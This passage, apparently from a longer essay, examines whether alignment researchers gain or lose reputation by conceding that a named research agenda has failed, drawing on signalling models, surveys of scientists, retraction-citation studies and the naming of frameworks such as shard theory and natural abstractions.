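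If an author knows that their idea has failed, keeping quiet rather than conceding raises their apparent chance of being skilled by about 8 percentage points when the failure is hidden, and lowers it by about 39 when the failure is visible. A one-in-five chance that a hidden failure later comes to light is enough to remove the advantage. A silent author then looks 52 per cent likely to be skilled if the failure has not surfaced and 3 per cent likely if it has. The average is 0.8 × 52.4 + 0.2 × 3.4 ≈ 42.6 per cent, slightly worse than conceding at once.

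In the ledger training example, another group ran the test that failed and presumably published the result, so Nadia Brandt would look bad if she ignored it. If she had run the test herself and no one else had seen the result, she would do better, on these numbers, to say nothing.

The advantage of silence also depends heavily on how often less skilled researchers admit their mistakes. The next table changes only that number.

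| Less skilled researchers who concede when wrong | Chance of being skilled after conceding | After silence, failure visible | After silence, failure hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% | 49% |
| 30% | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 59% |

When less skilled researchers concede 10 per cent of their failures, conceding is the better choice even if nobody would have found out. Only 4 of the 100 less skilled researchers concede, compared with 9 of the skilled, so a concession raises the audience's opinion of its author. At 22.5 per cent, the two groups concede equally often, and a concession does not change the audience's opinion. At 90 per cent, both groups are equally candid, so a concession shows only that its author was wrong, which is more common among the less skilled. Conceding then gains nothing, even when the failure is visible.

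These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them among alignment researchers. They would also change if people acted on the incentive. Skilled researchers who found a hidden failure might start keeping quiet too, and the audience would then have to interpret any remaining concessions differently.

### Able people who change their minds

In Falk and Zimmermann's model, strong people have nothing to learn, so changing one's mind can only look bad. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, instead considers a consultant who, before the outcome is known, reports twice on whether an investment will be profitable. Talented consultants have better information than mediocre ones, and both get more reliable information the second time.

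Changing one's mind can be a sign of talent if a talented consultant's information improves faster than a mediocre one's. Future pay is highest for a consultant who is right both times and lowest for one who is wrong both times. When new information conflicts with the first report, a mediocre consultant has little confidence in it and may repeat the first report, gambling on being right both times, while a talented one trusts the new information and switches. If pay rises steeply enough with perceived talent, a consultant who switches is more likely to be talented than one who doesn't, even before anyone knows who was right.

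But if the mediocre consultant's information improves faster, the talented one has more reason to stick with the first report. The mediocre one then does the same, and the second report becomes useless. So an audience needs to know who learns faster before it can interpret a change of mind. Strong alignment researchers plausibly learn more from a new experiment than weak ones do, in which case their concessions should count in their favour.

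Li's mediocre consultant stands firm even though the truth will come out. This limits the conclusion that silence helps only while failure is hidden, because that conclusion applies to someone who knows they are wrong. A researcher who only worries that they are wrong may still stay silent in the hope of being proved right.

Agreement from colleagues can make that bet more attractive. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a forecaster who may learn, before revising, whether a colleague's first forecast matched her own. If it did, she has more reason to expect that standing firm will prove right, and she may leave conflicting new evidence out of her report. Under some conditions, decisions are most accurate when she is told about only some agreements, and no disagreements, before she revises. Hearing nothing is then some evidence that her colleague disagreed, which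 makes it easier for her to change her mind. The benefit is small. In one illustration, this approach produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than telling her everything. Votes on a forum post could act like the colleague's agreement, since a high score may reassure an author just when a new result should trouble them.

### Avoiding the test

Researchers can also influence whether a failure becomes visible at all. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, consider an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The safe option reveals nothing about the expert's judgement, so their reputation stays where it was. If someone tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it succeeds. Without a bonus for success, the expert recommends it only if the probability of success is at least

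loss from failure / (loss from failure + gain from success),

with both measured in reputation. Suppose a little-known expert would gain 20 points from a success and lose 20 from a failure. They need a 50 per cent chance of success. A famous expert who would gain 5 and lose 35 needs 87.5 per cent. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that experts become more cautious as their standing rises, provided that the reputational cost of failure grows enough compared with the reward for success.

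A decisive test of a named agenda resembles the risky option. The better known Brandt is for ledger training, the more confident she may need to be before she arranges a test that everyone will hear about. If she doesn't run the test, she has no results to hide. An agenda's failure may also stay hidden even if nobody avoids a test, because decisive evidence about future AI systems is hard to get.

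Saying nothing can even improve a reputation. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models analysts who choose when to make a prediction. In the model, a silent analyst's reputation gradually rises, while any report lowers it in the short run, and later reports lower it more. These analysts have nothing to retract, but a researcher who puts off saying anything testable is in a similar position.

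*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) shows that experts who want to seem competent may avoid admitting uncertainty even when others can check their predictions. An expert has less to fear from saying "I don't know" if the audience can also tell that nobody could have answered the question. Similarly, if funders understood that an agenda's central problem was beyond current methods, they would have less reason to blame its author for failing to solve it.

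In *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) report some experimental evidence that unequal access to information plays a key role in when people persist with a past choice. They conclude that organisations could reduce this persistence by changing who knows what or by changing the rewards.

### What audiences actually reward

The worked example assumes an audience that cares only about skill. In *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence*, John, Jeong and colleagues (2019) studied 84 entrepreneurs pitching to investors in a competition, where the investors sometimes answered with contrary facts. The 20 entrepreneurs who backed down had 5.87 times the odds of reaching the final that the others had. About 11 of the 20 reached it, compared with about 11 of the other 64. In later experiments, observers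 judged people who refused to back down to be confident but unintelligent.

The model predicts this for visible failure, though the entrepreneurs who backed down may have been better in other ways. One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, has had other papers retracted, so an independent replication would be valuable. When the disagreement was about opinions instead of facts, the pattern reversed, and people who held firm looked more intelligent. Whether an alignment agenda has failed is often partly a matter of opinion.

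A visible failure may not damage the reputation of someone who carries on. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, told people about a chief executive whose company had almost finished developing a product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants rated an executive who finished the product about 0.4 standard deviations higher for integrity and benevolence than one who stopped. The difference for ability was smaller and not quite significant. In a second experiment, participants entrusted 29 per cent more money to someone who had chosen to continue. So a researcher who abandons a failing agenda might look competent but disloyal, especially to people who joined because of it.

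A third experiment gives less support to the idea that people persist to impress others. Participants were about as likely to continue when they knew someone would see their choice as when they knew nobody would. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have internalised what others would think. If so, they would feel bad about conceding even when nobody was watching.

An audience might instead value candour for its own sake. In the worked example, a researcher would gain by conceding even a hidden failure if candour earned credit worth more than 8 percentage points. Surveys of scientists are a better guide to the size of that credit than any model. A researcher who cares about the truth might also accept the loss, and one who wants AI systems to be safe has a reason not to let other people build on a method that doesn't work. But if skilled and less skilled researchers are equally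 honest, their concessions look like those in the bottom row of the table, where admitting a mistake is admirable but still lowers the audience's estimate of the author's skill.

Specialists don't need to rely so heavily on such inferences, because they can read the work. Suppose a specialist has studied Brandt's papers and is 90 per cent sure that she is skilled (odds of 9 to 1). Skilled researchers in the example concede 9 per cent of the time and others 12 per cent, so a concession changes the odds to 9 × 9/12 = 6.75 to 1, or 87 per cent. If she stayed silent about a hidden failure, the specialist's estimate would be just over 90 per cent. Conceding therefore leaves the estimate about 3 points lower than silence would, compared with 8 points lower among people who know nothing else about her.

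The specialist is also more likely to spot the failure independently, and then silence would hurt Brandt far more than conceding. But an obscure agenda may have only a handful of such readers. If the people who fund and hire Brandt know ledger training mainly by its name, she could lose the specialists' respect by keeping quiet and still be better off professionally.

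## What happens to scientists who admit they were wrong

Scientists asked to imagine a colleague whose result has failed generally think better of the colleague for accepting the failure than for disputing it. Citation records also suggest that authors who report their own errors lose little by doing so, although scientists who have a paper retracted for any reason tend to stop publishing earlier than their peers. Nearly all of this evidence concerns single findings, mostly in psychology and medicine, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen if someone like Nadia Brandt gave up the framework she is known for.

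### Ratings after a failed replication

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists, most of them psychologists, to imagine that an independent laboratory had failed to replicate a finding. The laboratory ran a large study and found no effect, then adjusted the methods and again found none. It published the failed replication and blogged that the original effect was probably a false positive.

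About half the participants imagined that the finding was their own and that they were particularly proud of it, while the rest imagined that it was another scientist's. In the scenario, the original scientist then wrote online either that "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or that they doubted the replication and still thought the effect was real. Participants answered 15 questions about the damage to the scientist's reputation, such as whether people would suspect questionable research practices or refuse to collaborate. The table gives the average scores, from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a worse reputation.

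| Whose finding failed | Scientist admits being wrong | Scientist stands by the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Another scientist's | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 |

When the finding was another scientist's, an admission improved the score by about half a standard deviation. It helped most on questions about the original study, where the averages were 2.04 and 2.55. On social questions, including whether participants would want to collaborate, the averages were 2.23 and 2.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So an admission may clear a scientist of suspicion without making colleagues more willing to work with them.

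Fetterman and Sassenberg did not include a story in which the finding held up, so they can't say how much of the lost reputation an admission restores. They also recruited many participants through Twitter, where scientists may have been unusually sympathetic to replication and to people who accept its results.

Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, put similar questions to 4,786 US adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers, about half of them faculty. Respondents first rated the ability and ethics of "Researcher X" knowing only that X had found an interesting result and published it. They then rated X again after each of eight versions of what happened next. For four of these, the US adults' ratings changed as follows, in standard deviations:

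| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study successfully | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated the study, failed, and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated the study, failed, and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without a follow-up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

When another researcher's replication failed, X's ratings fell slightly to moderately, and they were particularly low if X criticised the replication. But if X agreed that the original result might be wrong, or ran a new study to find out why the results differed, both ratings rose above their starting point. Either response raised X's ethics rating more than a successful replication did. The psychology researchers gave broadly similar answers, though they were more forgiving of X for moving on.

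The second row of the table bears on hidden failure, the case where silence was the better choice in the worked example about skilled and less skilled researchers. If X had not published the failed repeat, other people would have known only about X's interesting published result, which is all respondents knew when they gave their first ratings. Respondents rated X higher than that, even for ability, when they learned that X had published the failure. They may have assumed that poor researchers rarely publish their own failures, or their approval of X's honesty may have influenced their view of X's competence.

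They may also have been describing how they thought science ought to work. They knew nothing else about X, and they saw several possible responses in a row, which made the honest ones stand out. An employer comparing X with another candidate would also see that the other candidate's result had held up.

A survey by Ebersole and colleagues suggests that scientists expect employers to favour exciting results over reliable ones. Respondents compared a scientist whose results were boring but certain with one whose results were exciting but uncertain. By wide margins, more psychology researchers thought the boring scientist was the better and more ethical of the two, but more also thought the exciting one was likelier to get a job, keep it and be celebrated. The general public, who have less experience of academic hiring, expected the boring scientist to do better in the job market.

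Adam Fetterman's group later studied public opinion in five experiments, published in *Public Understanding of Science* in 2025. *Common*, a University of Houston news article by Fickman, describes one in which 500 people read a made-up report about a scientist whose research had failed to replicate. The researchers compared three replies from the scientist: admitting being wrong, refusing to admit it, and declining to comment. The first two were worded much as in 2015. Participants rated the scientist who admitted being wrong as more expert, honest and benevolent than the scientist who gave either of the other replies.

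Including "no comment" makes the experiment more realistic, since a researcher who doesn't want to concede can often just say nothing. The admission also increased trust in science and, to some extent, support for funding it. But members of the public don't sit on grant panels, and Fickman gives the direction of these effects but not their size. In a separate study, Fetterman's group found that students gave higher competence ratings to professors they saw as willing to admit mistakes. Students who already liked a professor may have been more likely to credit them with both.

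### Do women pay more?

Ashburn-Nardo, Moss-Racusin and colleagues (2022), in *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, tested their prediction that people judge a woman more harshly than a man when her work fails to replicate. In a preregistered experiment, 360 working adults recruited online read a fictional news article about a male or female psychologist whose finding had or had not replicated. The researchers then repeated the experiment with students.

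Both groups rated the psychologist much lower after a failure. The ratings covered competence, likability, integrity and whether participants would want any future contact with the psychologist. The penalty was no larger for women than for men.

Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues also counted the men and women on a blog that ranked psychologists by their estimated risk of false discoveries. About a third were women, and they ranked no worse than the men. Whether a third is proportionate depends on how many women published the sort of work the blog examined. The paper cites an earlier finding that women were 34 per cent of first authors in a sample of issues of social psychology's flagship journal. That would make a third unremarkable, but it covers only one journal.

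These experiments measured the penalty for a failed replication, since the articles varied the outcome of the replication and not the psychologist's reply to it. They don't show whether people would react differently to a woman who conceded than to a man who did. The size of the penalty also makes it harder to dismiss scientists' worries. Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues compared a failed replication with a successful one, while Ebersole and colleagues compared it with no further information, which probably explains part of why one penalty was large and the other modest.

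### How exaggerated is the fear?

Participants who imagined their own finding failing to replicate expected an average reputation score of 2.87, where higher scores mean more harm. Those judging another scientist gave an average of 2.24, about one standard deviation lower. Fetterman and Sassenberg take this gap as evidence that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication would harm their reputations. They suggest that the harshest critics are the easiest to remember, or that many scientists are privately lenient but wrongly believe their colleagues are not.

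*Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* describes how the psychologist John Bargh answered a failed replication of his work with a blog post titled "Nothing in their heads", suggesting that the researchers who ran the replication might be incompetent. Later replications of other work by Bargh also failed, and a consensus formed that incompetence was not the explanation. In 2014, a special issue of the journal *Social Psychology* set off another public quarrel, known as "repligate". According to Ebersole and colleagues, that quarrel was about one article, while the other 14 met with ordinary scientific debate even though most of them reported failures to replicate. A psychologist who remembered only the quarrel would therefore have overestimated how often failed replications lead to one.

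The wording of Fetterman and Sassenberg's questions suggests another explanation for the gap. Participants who imagined that their own finding had failed rated statements beginning "Other scientists would", while those who imagined that someone else's had failed rated statements beginning "I would". People who like to think of themselves as fair may understate how harshly they would judge a colleague, so the first group's predictions could be more accurate than they seem.

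Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking a third group to predict how other scientists would judge another scientist. If the group's average were near 2.87, the gap would reflect how scientists see their peers, or how generously they describe themselves. If it were near 2.24, scientists would be exaggerating the danger to themselves in particular. Either way, learning how colleagues actually behave would require observing their decisions.

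Even if the fear is exaggerated, it is mainly a fear of having failed. Participants imagining their own failure expected to lose about as much reputation if they stood firm (2.90) as if they admitted they were wrong (2.85). The main exception was that they expected an admission to raise slightly more suspicion of their other work, whereas participants judging someone else tended to be more suspicious of a scientist who refused to admit the error. Fetterman and Sassenberg found it curious that participants otherwise expected no extra harm to their reputation from an admission, given how seldom scientists seem to make one.

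So an exaggerated fear of losing face does not fully explain why a scientist would refuse to concede a failure that everyone can see. The fear may have more effect before the work is tested. Scientists who imagined a replication of their own work were slightly less favourable to the push for more replication than those who imagined a replication of someone else's (2.43 against 2.19 on a five-point scale, where 5 meant replications are unimportant). Someone who dreads a failed replication may put off sharing the materials another group would need to run it.

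### Citations after a retraction

Retractions provide evidence of how scientists treat colleagues in practice. Journals retract papers that readers should no longer rely on, whether because of fraud, plagiarism or an honest mistake. Researchers can check whether other scientists cite the author's earlier papers less after a retraction. Those papers were already finished, so a change in the author's later work can't explain a drop in their citations.

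*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared scientists' papers from before a retraction with closely matched papers by other scientists. After a single retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year, even for papers published up to a decade before. But the loss disappeared when the scientists had reported the error themselves.

This is the most encouraging result for anyone thinking of admitting a mistake, because it concerns what scientists did with real papers, but it doesn't show that reporting the error saved the authors' citations. People who fabricate data have little reason to report it, so the self-reported cases were probably more innocent on average. Authors who came forward may also have already been more careful and more trusted by their colleagues. A fair comparison would use honest mistakes of similar seriousness, some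 found by the author and some by a critic.

In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) separated retractions for honest mistakes from those for misconduct. They followed 376 faculty members at US medical schools who had a paper retracted, along with 759 others who had published in the same journals at the same time. An honest mistake might be using a contaminated sample or, as one team did, analysing a butterfly's genes in a study of a dragonfly. Relative to the comparison group, citations to an author's earlier papers fell by 8.2 per cent after a retraction for a mistake and by 17.6 per cent after one for misconduct. Across all retractions, the loss seemed to be permanent and to grow with time.

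The average loss of 8.2 per cent is compatible with the result for authors who reported their own errors, because critics may have found some of the mistakes. If authors had reported half of the mistakes themselves and lost nothing, the average loss for the other half would have to be about 16.4 per cent, nearly as much as for misconduct. This example shows only that both results could be true, because Azoulay and colleagues did not separate the mistakes by who reported them, and the two studies covered different scientists.

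They also compared the most cited quarter of the authors with the rest.

| | Loss after an honest mistake | Loss after misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | 7.6% | 17.4% |
| Everyone else | 9.2% | 9.5% |

The statistics support the conclusion that eminent authors lose more for misconduct than for a mistake. The other differences are less certain.

Azoulay and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule. Suppose readers believe with probability p that a scientist is reliable, and that unreliable scientists have papers retracted α times as often as reliable ones. After a retraction, the probability should fall to

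p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

Careful people make mistakes too, so α might be 2 for an honest mistake, meaning that unreliable scientists make one twice as often as reliable scientists do. An eminent scientist whom readers think 90 per cent likely to be reliable would then drop to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 2) ≈ 82 per cent, a loss of 8 points. A middling scientist who starts at 50 per cent would drop to 33 per cent, a loss of 17. If α is 25, as it might be for fraud, they drop to 26 and 4 per cent, so the eminent scientist loses more. These values of α are only illustrative, but they show how fraud can hurt an eminent scientist more than a middling one even when an honest mistake hurts the eminent scientist less.

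By this reasoning, Brandt would lose less by conceding if readers already trusted her and saw ledger training as an honest mistake. A researcher with a middling reputation would risk the most, because readers would still be making up their minds about her. But readers don't always draw the conclusions that the evidence supports. Misconduct accounted for 38 per cent of eminent authors' retractions and 42 per cent of other authors', a small difference. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that eminent authors may suffer more for misconduct partly because their scandals get more publicity.

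Blame also falls unevenly within a team. *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (Jin, Jones and colleagues, 2018) found that a retraction did little harm to citations of earlier work by the team's eminent members. Azoulay and colleagues, discussing this research, note that junior members often suffered badly and that some saw their careers end. The 2018 study excluded self-reported errors, so it describes cases in which nobody on the team admitted the error first.

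A named agenda might shift some of the blame back to its founder, because readers know whose idea it was. They might still be harder on Brandt's assistant, because all of the assistant's papers are about ledger training. By conceding, Brandt would risk both their reputations.

### Leaving and staying

Losing a job would matter much more than losing 8 per cent of one's citations. *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2023) used a database of retractions to follow 14,579 authors who had papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9 per cent stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before.

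Some of these people would have left anyway, such as a student who planned to publish one paper and then take a job outside research. To allow for this, Memon and colleagues matched 2,743 of the authors with others who had no retraction but had the same gender, discipline and a similar publishing record. The authors with a retraction still left earlier. The gap was wider when the retraction got more attention online, although about 64 per cent of the retracted papers got none.

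Authors who had published their first paper within the previous three years were much more likely than others to leave around the time of the retraction. Authors who retracted because of a mistake were less likely to leave at that point than those involved in misconduct or plagiarism, but mistakes accounted for only about a quarter of the papers. The overall figures therefore exaggerate the risk for someone who has made an honest error. The publicity result may be misleading for the same reason, since fraud makes the news more often than honest error does.

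Women made up 30 per cent of the authors who left around the time of the retraction, compared with 25.5 per cent of those who left later or stayed. The women may have been earlier in their careers, so this doesn't contradict the experiments in which women and men suffered equally for a failed replication.

Scientists who continued publishing after a retraction kept and gained more collaborators than similar authors without one, although the collaborators they kept were generally less senior and less productive. Perhaps the best-placed colleagues had other options and stopped working with them, or perhaps the scientists sought more partners to rebuild their standing. Publication records alone can't show which explanation is correct.

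American Scientist's *Retraction Reactions* reports that 22 Nobel laureates have had papers retracted, though most have had only one. It argues that many publishers and scientists now treat retraction as a punishment for misconduct, and that it would lose some of its stigma if journals used it more often for honest errors. Retraction notices often leave unclear whether the cause was error or misconduct, but an author who explains the mistake publicly can remove the doubt.

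According to The Scientist's *Self Correction*, Pamela Ronald, who studies how rice plants recognise bacteria, announced at a conference that the conclusions of two of her papers, from 2009 and 2011, were probably wrong. The audience gasped, and one man covered his face and shook his head. Ronald retracted both papers, one of them from *Science*. Colleagues and the blog Retraction Watch praised her.

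Matthew Vess, a psychologist, responded similarly when two attempts to replicate one of his results failed. He declined the journal's invitation to write a rejoinder, saying he was dismayed by the failures but found the critics' interpretation fair. Ebersole and colleagues say it is hard to imagine that this damaged his reputation. The same could be said of the psychologists who publicly withdrew support for their own findings in the Loss-of-Confidence Project. But people tell such stories because they ended well or set a good example. They would be much less likely to tell one about a junior researcher who quietly lost a job for admitting a mistake.

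### From one result to a whole agenda

In most of the surveys, everyone knew that the finding had failed. Usually an independent laboratory had tested it, and in Fetterman and Sassenberg's story it had failed twice. An alignment agenda seldom fails so plainly. If half of Brandt's readers thought her test was unfair, they might see a concession as a loss of nerve, and she would get less credit than Vess did for accepting a clear result. John and colleagues found that people tend to admire firmness more when they think a dispute is about opinion.

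Vess also gave up one result, while Brandt would be giving up most of her published work. This makes the citation studies hard to apply to her. Azoulay and colleagues wanted to measure distrust of the author rather than the collapse of the idea, so they excluded each author's earlier papers in the same narrow field as the retracted one. That removed only about 12 per cent of the earlier papers. Suppose Brandt gets 200 citations a year, 180 of them to her work on ledger training. An 8.2 per cent loss on the other 20 would be fewer than two citations a year. The study was not designed to measure what would happen to the 180, which would matter far more to her.

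If the founder of an agenda admitted to being wrong, colleagues would share the loss. In *Retractions* (2014), Azoulay, Furman and colleagues examined more than 1,100 retractions and found that related papers lost 5 to 10 per cent of their citations for years afterwards. The losses were larger when the retraction involved fraud. A founder may therefore face pressure not to concede from colleagues who have done nothing wrong and may sincerely think the founder is giving up too soon. The surveys did not cover this pressure, because Researcher X had no students or co-workers who depended on the result.

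Forum posts have no equivalent of a retraction notice. An alignment researcher can admit an error in a long essay, a comment or one sentence near the end of an unrelated post. This makes it easier to explain an honest mistake fully, but also to admit it where few people will see it. Anyone studying what happens to researchers who admit errors would first have to decide which of these admissions count.

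A study of real careers would need to start with a list of agendas drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, since a list of famous concessions would miss the forgotten ones. For each agenda, specialists who didn't know what happened to the author should judge when the evidence turned against the agenda and how strong that evidence was. The researchers would then record whether the author conceded, renamed the work, dropped it without comment or kept going, and follow the author's grants, jobs and collaborators for several years. They should compare authors who conceded with authors who didn't but whose agendas failed just as badly, because a comparison with successful authors would mix the effects of conceding with the effects of failing.

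Alignment research is probably too small for this to give a precise answer. Suppose 60 per cent of authors who kept quiet won their next grant, compared with 50 per cent of those who conceded. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the study would need about 385 authors in each group:

7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. Arb Research's 2025 review lists roughly 70 agendas. If half of them failed and half of the failed agendas' authors conceded, the groups who did and did not concede would each have 17 or 18 members, and the study could reliably detect only a difference of more than 40 percentage points between them.

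An experiment with funders would be more practical. Researchers could give grantmakers short descriptions of invented applicants and ask them to divide a budget, telling them that some of the money would go to real applicants with similar records. One applicant would have admitted the failure of a named agenda before anyone else noticed it, and another only after a critic published a test. A third would have renamed the work, and a fourth would have said nothing about a failure that the grantmaker could not see. Other versions would drop the agenda's name or replace the agenda with a single result, to test whether admitting failure reduces funding more for applicants known for a framework.

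The same experiment could test whether alignment researchers overestimate how much funding they would lose by admitting a mistake. Before the grantmakers decided, researchers would predict how much each applicant would receive, and earn a small payment for accuracy. Comparing the predictions with the awards would show the size of any overestimate, without asking anyone how forgiving they are.

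## What coining a name for a framework gains and costs

Nadia Brandt might find it easier to give up her method if she had never named it ledger training, but fewer people would know about it. The argument about named agendas starts from the premise that a coined name and a public series tie an idea to a person. In alignment research they often do, sometimes very closely, although the tie can weaken as other people adopt the name.

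### What a name does

John Wentworth has written many posts about his idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Because he named it the natural abstraction hypothesis, a newcomer can look up LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, which defines the idea and lists posts about it by him and others. Without the name, the newcomer would have to work out which posts belonged together.

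Names also attract citations. In *Read my lips*, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026) criticise their own field, the psychology of work, for introducing too many constructs. A construct is something, such as job satisfaction, that psychologists infer from measurements. An article that introduces a construct may receive hundreds or thousands of citations, which universities consider when they decide on promotions. So researchers have a career reason to coin a term whether or not the field needs it.

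A name can also show readers whom to credit or blame. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, summarises and criticises Wentworth's agenda. It opens with an epistemic status note, a statement of how confident the writers are and why, that begins "We're not John Wentworth". They had checked their understanding with him in person, but they probably still expected readers to identify the agenda with him.

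Readers similarly associate Alex Turner with shard theory, which holds that training gives a mind many separate motives, or shards, that different situations set off, instead of a single goal. In the comments on his *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), an essay about misleading terminology, Turner imagines a mind that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it ends up with fewer dogs and diamonds, and the shards have a reason to settle on a better way of making decisions. Because the theory had a name, a reader who wanted to know where this process would end could identify whom to expect an answer from: he remarked that none of "the main shard-theory proponents" had answered the question when he asked it before.

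Newcomers can join a named agenda, and then the name no longer belongs to one person. The Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the topic, and it lists four of them, with Wentworth first. The outputs it lists include Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation, and the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a proposal by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways. If Wentworth's mathematics failed, other people would probably keep working under the label.

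### Problems, methods, hypotheses and teams

How much a name commits its author to depends on what it names.

| Name | What it refers to | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | A problem: how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of | The question is confused, or the answer doesn't matter |
| Iterated amplification | A method: supervising strong AI systems by splitting up their tasks | The tasks don't break up well, or errors slip through |
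| Shard theory | A hypothesis about how training produces motives | Motives form in some other way |
| Natural abstraction hypothesis | A hypothesis about which concepts minds learn | Different minds learn very different concepts |
| Infra-Bayesianism | A mathematical framework for reasoning with imperfect hypotheses | The theorems are correct but don't help make AI safe |
| Alignment Research Center | A team | It closes |

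A method can't be false in the way a hypothesis can. It can fail to work, but its author can usually change a step and try again, so it may be years before anyone has to admit that the whole approach was a mistake. Infra-Bayesianism is harder to classify because mathematicians can prove its theorems whatever happens in AI. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to create it, could be wrong only about what it is useful for.

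Researchers who name a problem risk the least. If someone known for embedded agency reported that every attempted solution had failed, readers might conclude that the problem was even harder than they had thought. But a problem can be badly posed. In the discussion of Turner's essay, one commenter mocked people who worry about "goal-directed optimisers" and hope to find out later what those are. He compared them to someone who points to a spot on a blank map, declares that a dragon lives there, then admits not knowing what a dragon is.

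A team can abandon all its original ideas and keep its name if the name doesn't refer to any of them. The Alignment Research Center could drop iterated amplification without renaming itself, but a hypothetical Ledger Training Institute would need a new name if it dropped ledger training.

Hypotheses and methods may also avoid clear failure because each has some evidence in its favour. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* (2026) makes this point about overlapping concepts in research on how students manage their own learning, observing that attempts to find the single best one rarely produce a definitive winner. One alternative it considers is organising research around problems instead of theories.

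### One hypothesis, several claims

Even a name for a single hypothesis can cover several claims. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about abstractions, which are short summaries of complicated systems that leave out most of the detail. For example, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves. Jenner and colleagues point out that people sometimes conflate the hypothesis's claim that many minds learn similar abstractions with its claim that a particular kind of mathematics describes these abstractions well.

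They then divide the hypothesis further. Together with the plan to use it for AI safety, Wentworth's agenda contains at least five claims:

1. The world allows good summaries. Someone who tracks the voltages on a computer chip can predict what the computer will do almost as well as someone who tracks every electron.
2. Most minds use some of the same summaries. One may keep track of a gear's speed and another of its temperature, but none follows the motion of a single atom inside it.
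3. These summaries form a roughly discrete set. In principle, a mind could track aω + bT, where ω is the gear's speed, T is its temperature, and a and b are any numbers. That would allow endless slightly different abstractions, but most minds settle on a limited number of distinct ones.
4. The summaries consist of redundant information, which many parts of a system share, or of information that the system conserves.
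5. A theory of all this would help researchers make AI safe, for example by helping them find the concepts inside a neural network.

The first claim is fairly uncontroversial, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Separately trained networks often learn similar features, and researchers have found human chess concepts in the chess program AlphaZero. But Jenner and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations. Charlie Steiner, a critic of the agenda, questions the third claim, suggesting that there may be too many very similar abstractions for the idea to be useful. Steven Byrnes argues that the agenda doesn't address the most important obstacles to alignment, which could be true even if the first four claims are right.

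Suppose that each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all five are true is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent,

so at least one is probably false. The chance that all five are false is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The real claims aren't independent, since minds could hardly share good summaries if the world didn't allow any. But a name that covers several claims will often lose one of them and very seldom lose them all. People can then disagree about whether the hypothesis has failed even when they agree about every piece of evidence.

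The wording of a claim can vary too. LessWrong's definition, which comes from one of Wentworth's posts, describes the summaries as "exactly" the concepts people typically use. In a shorter statement that refers readers to the same post, Wentworth claims only that most human concepts work this way. One exception would refute the first version but not the second.

Wentworth agreed with much of the critique. He admitted being "a bit overexcited" and making too strong a claim about how simple the summaries must be. He also accepted that his theorems dealt with infinite systems while real abstractions occur in finite ones, and said that the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. These were real concessions, made publicly to the people who had found the faults, but they were relatively easy to make because he could give up a step in the argument and keep both the hypothesis and its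 name.

### How psychologists multiply names

In 1904, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are the same because they have the same name. Truman Kelley later described the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things are different because they have different names. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* gives Kelley's example of "intelligence" and "achievement", two words that he thought psychologists used for one thing. More recently, in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, Wulff and Mata (2025) gave the example of grit and conscientiousness questionnaires, which may both ask people whether they finish whatever they begin.

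Pride may be one reason there are so many names. Mischel, then president of the Association for Psychological Science, joked in his column *The Toothbrush Problem* (2008) that psychologists treat each other's theories like toothbrushes, because no self-respecting person wants to use someone else's.

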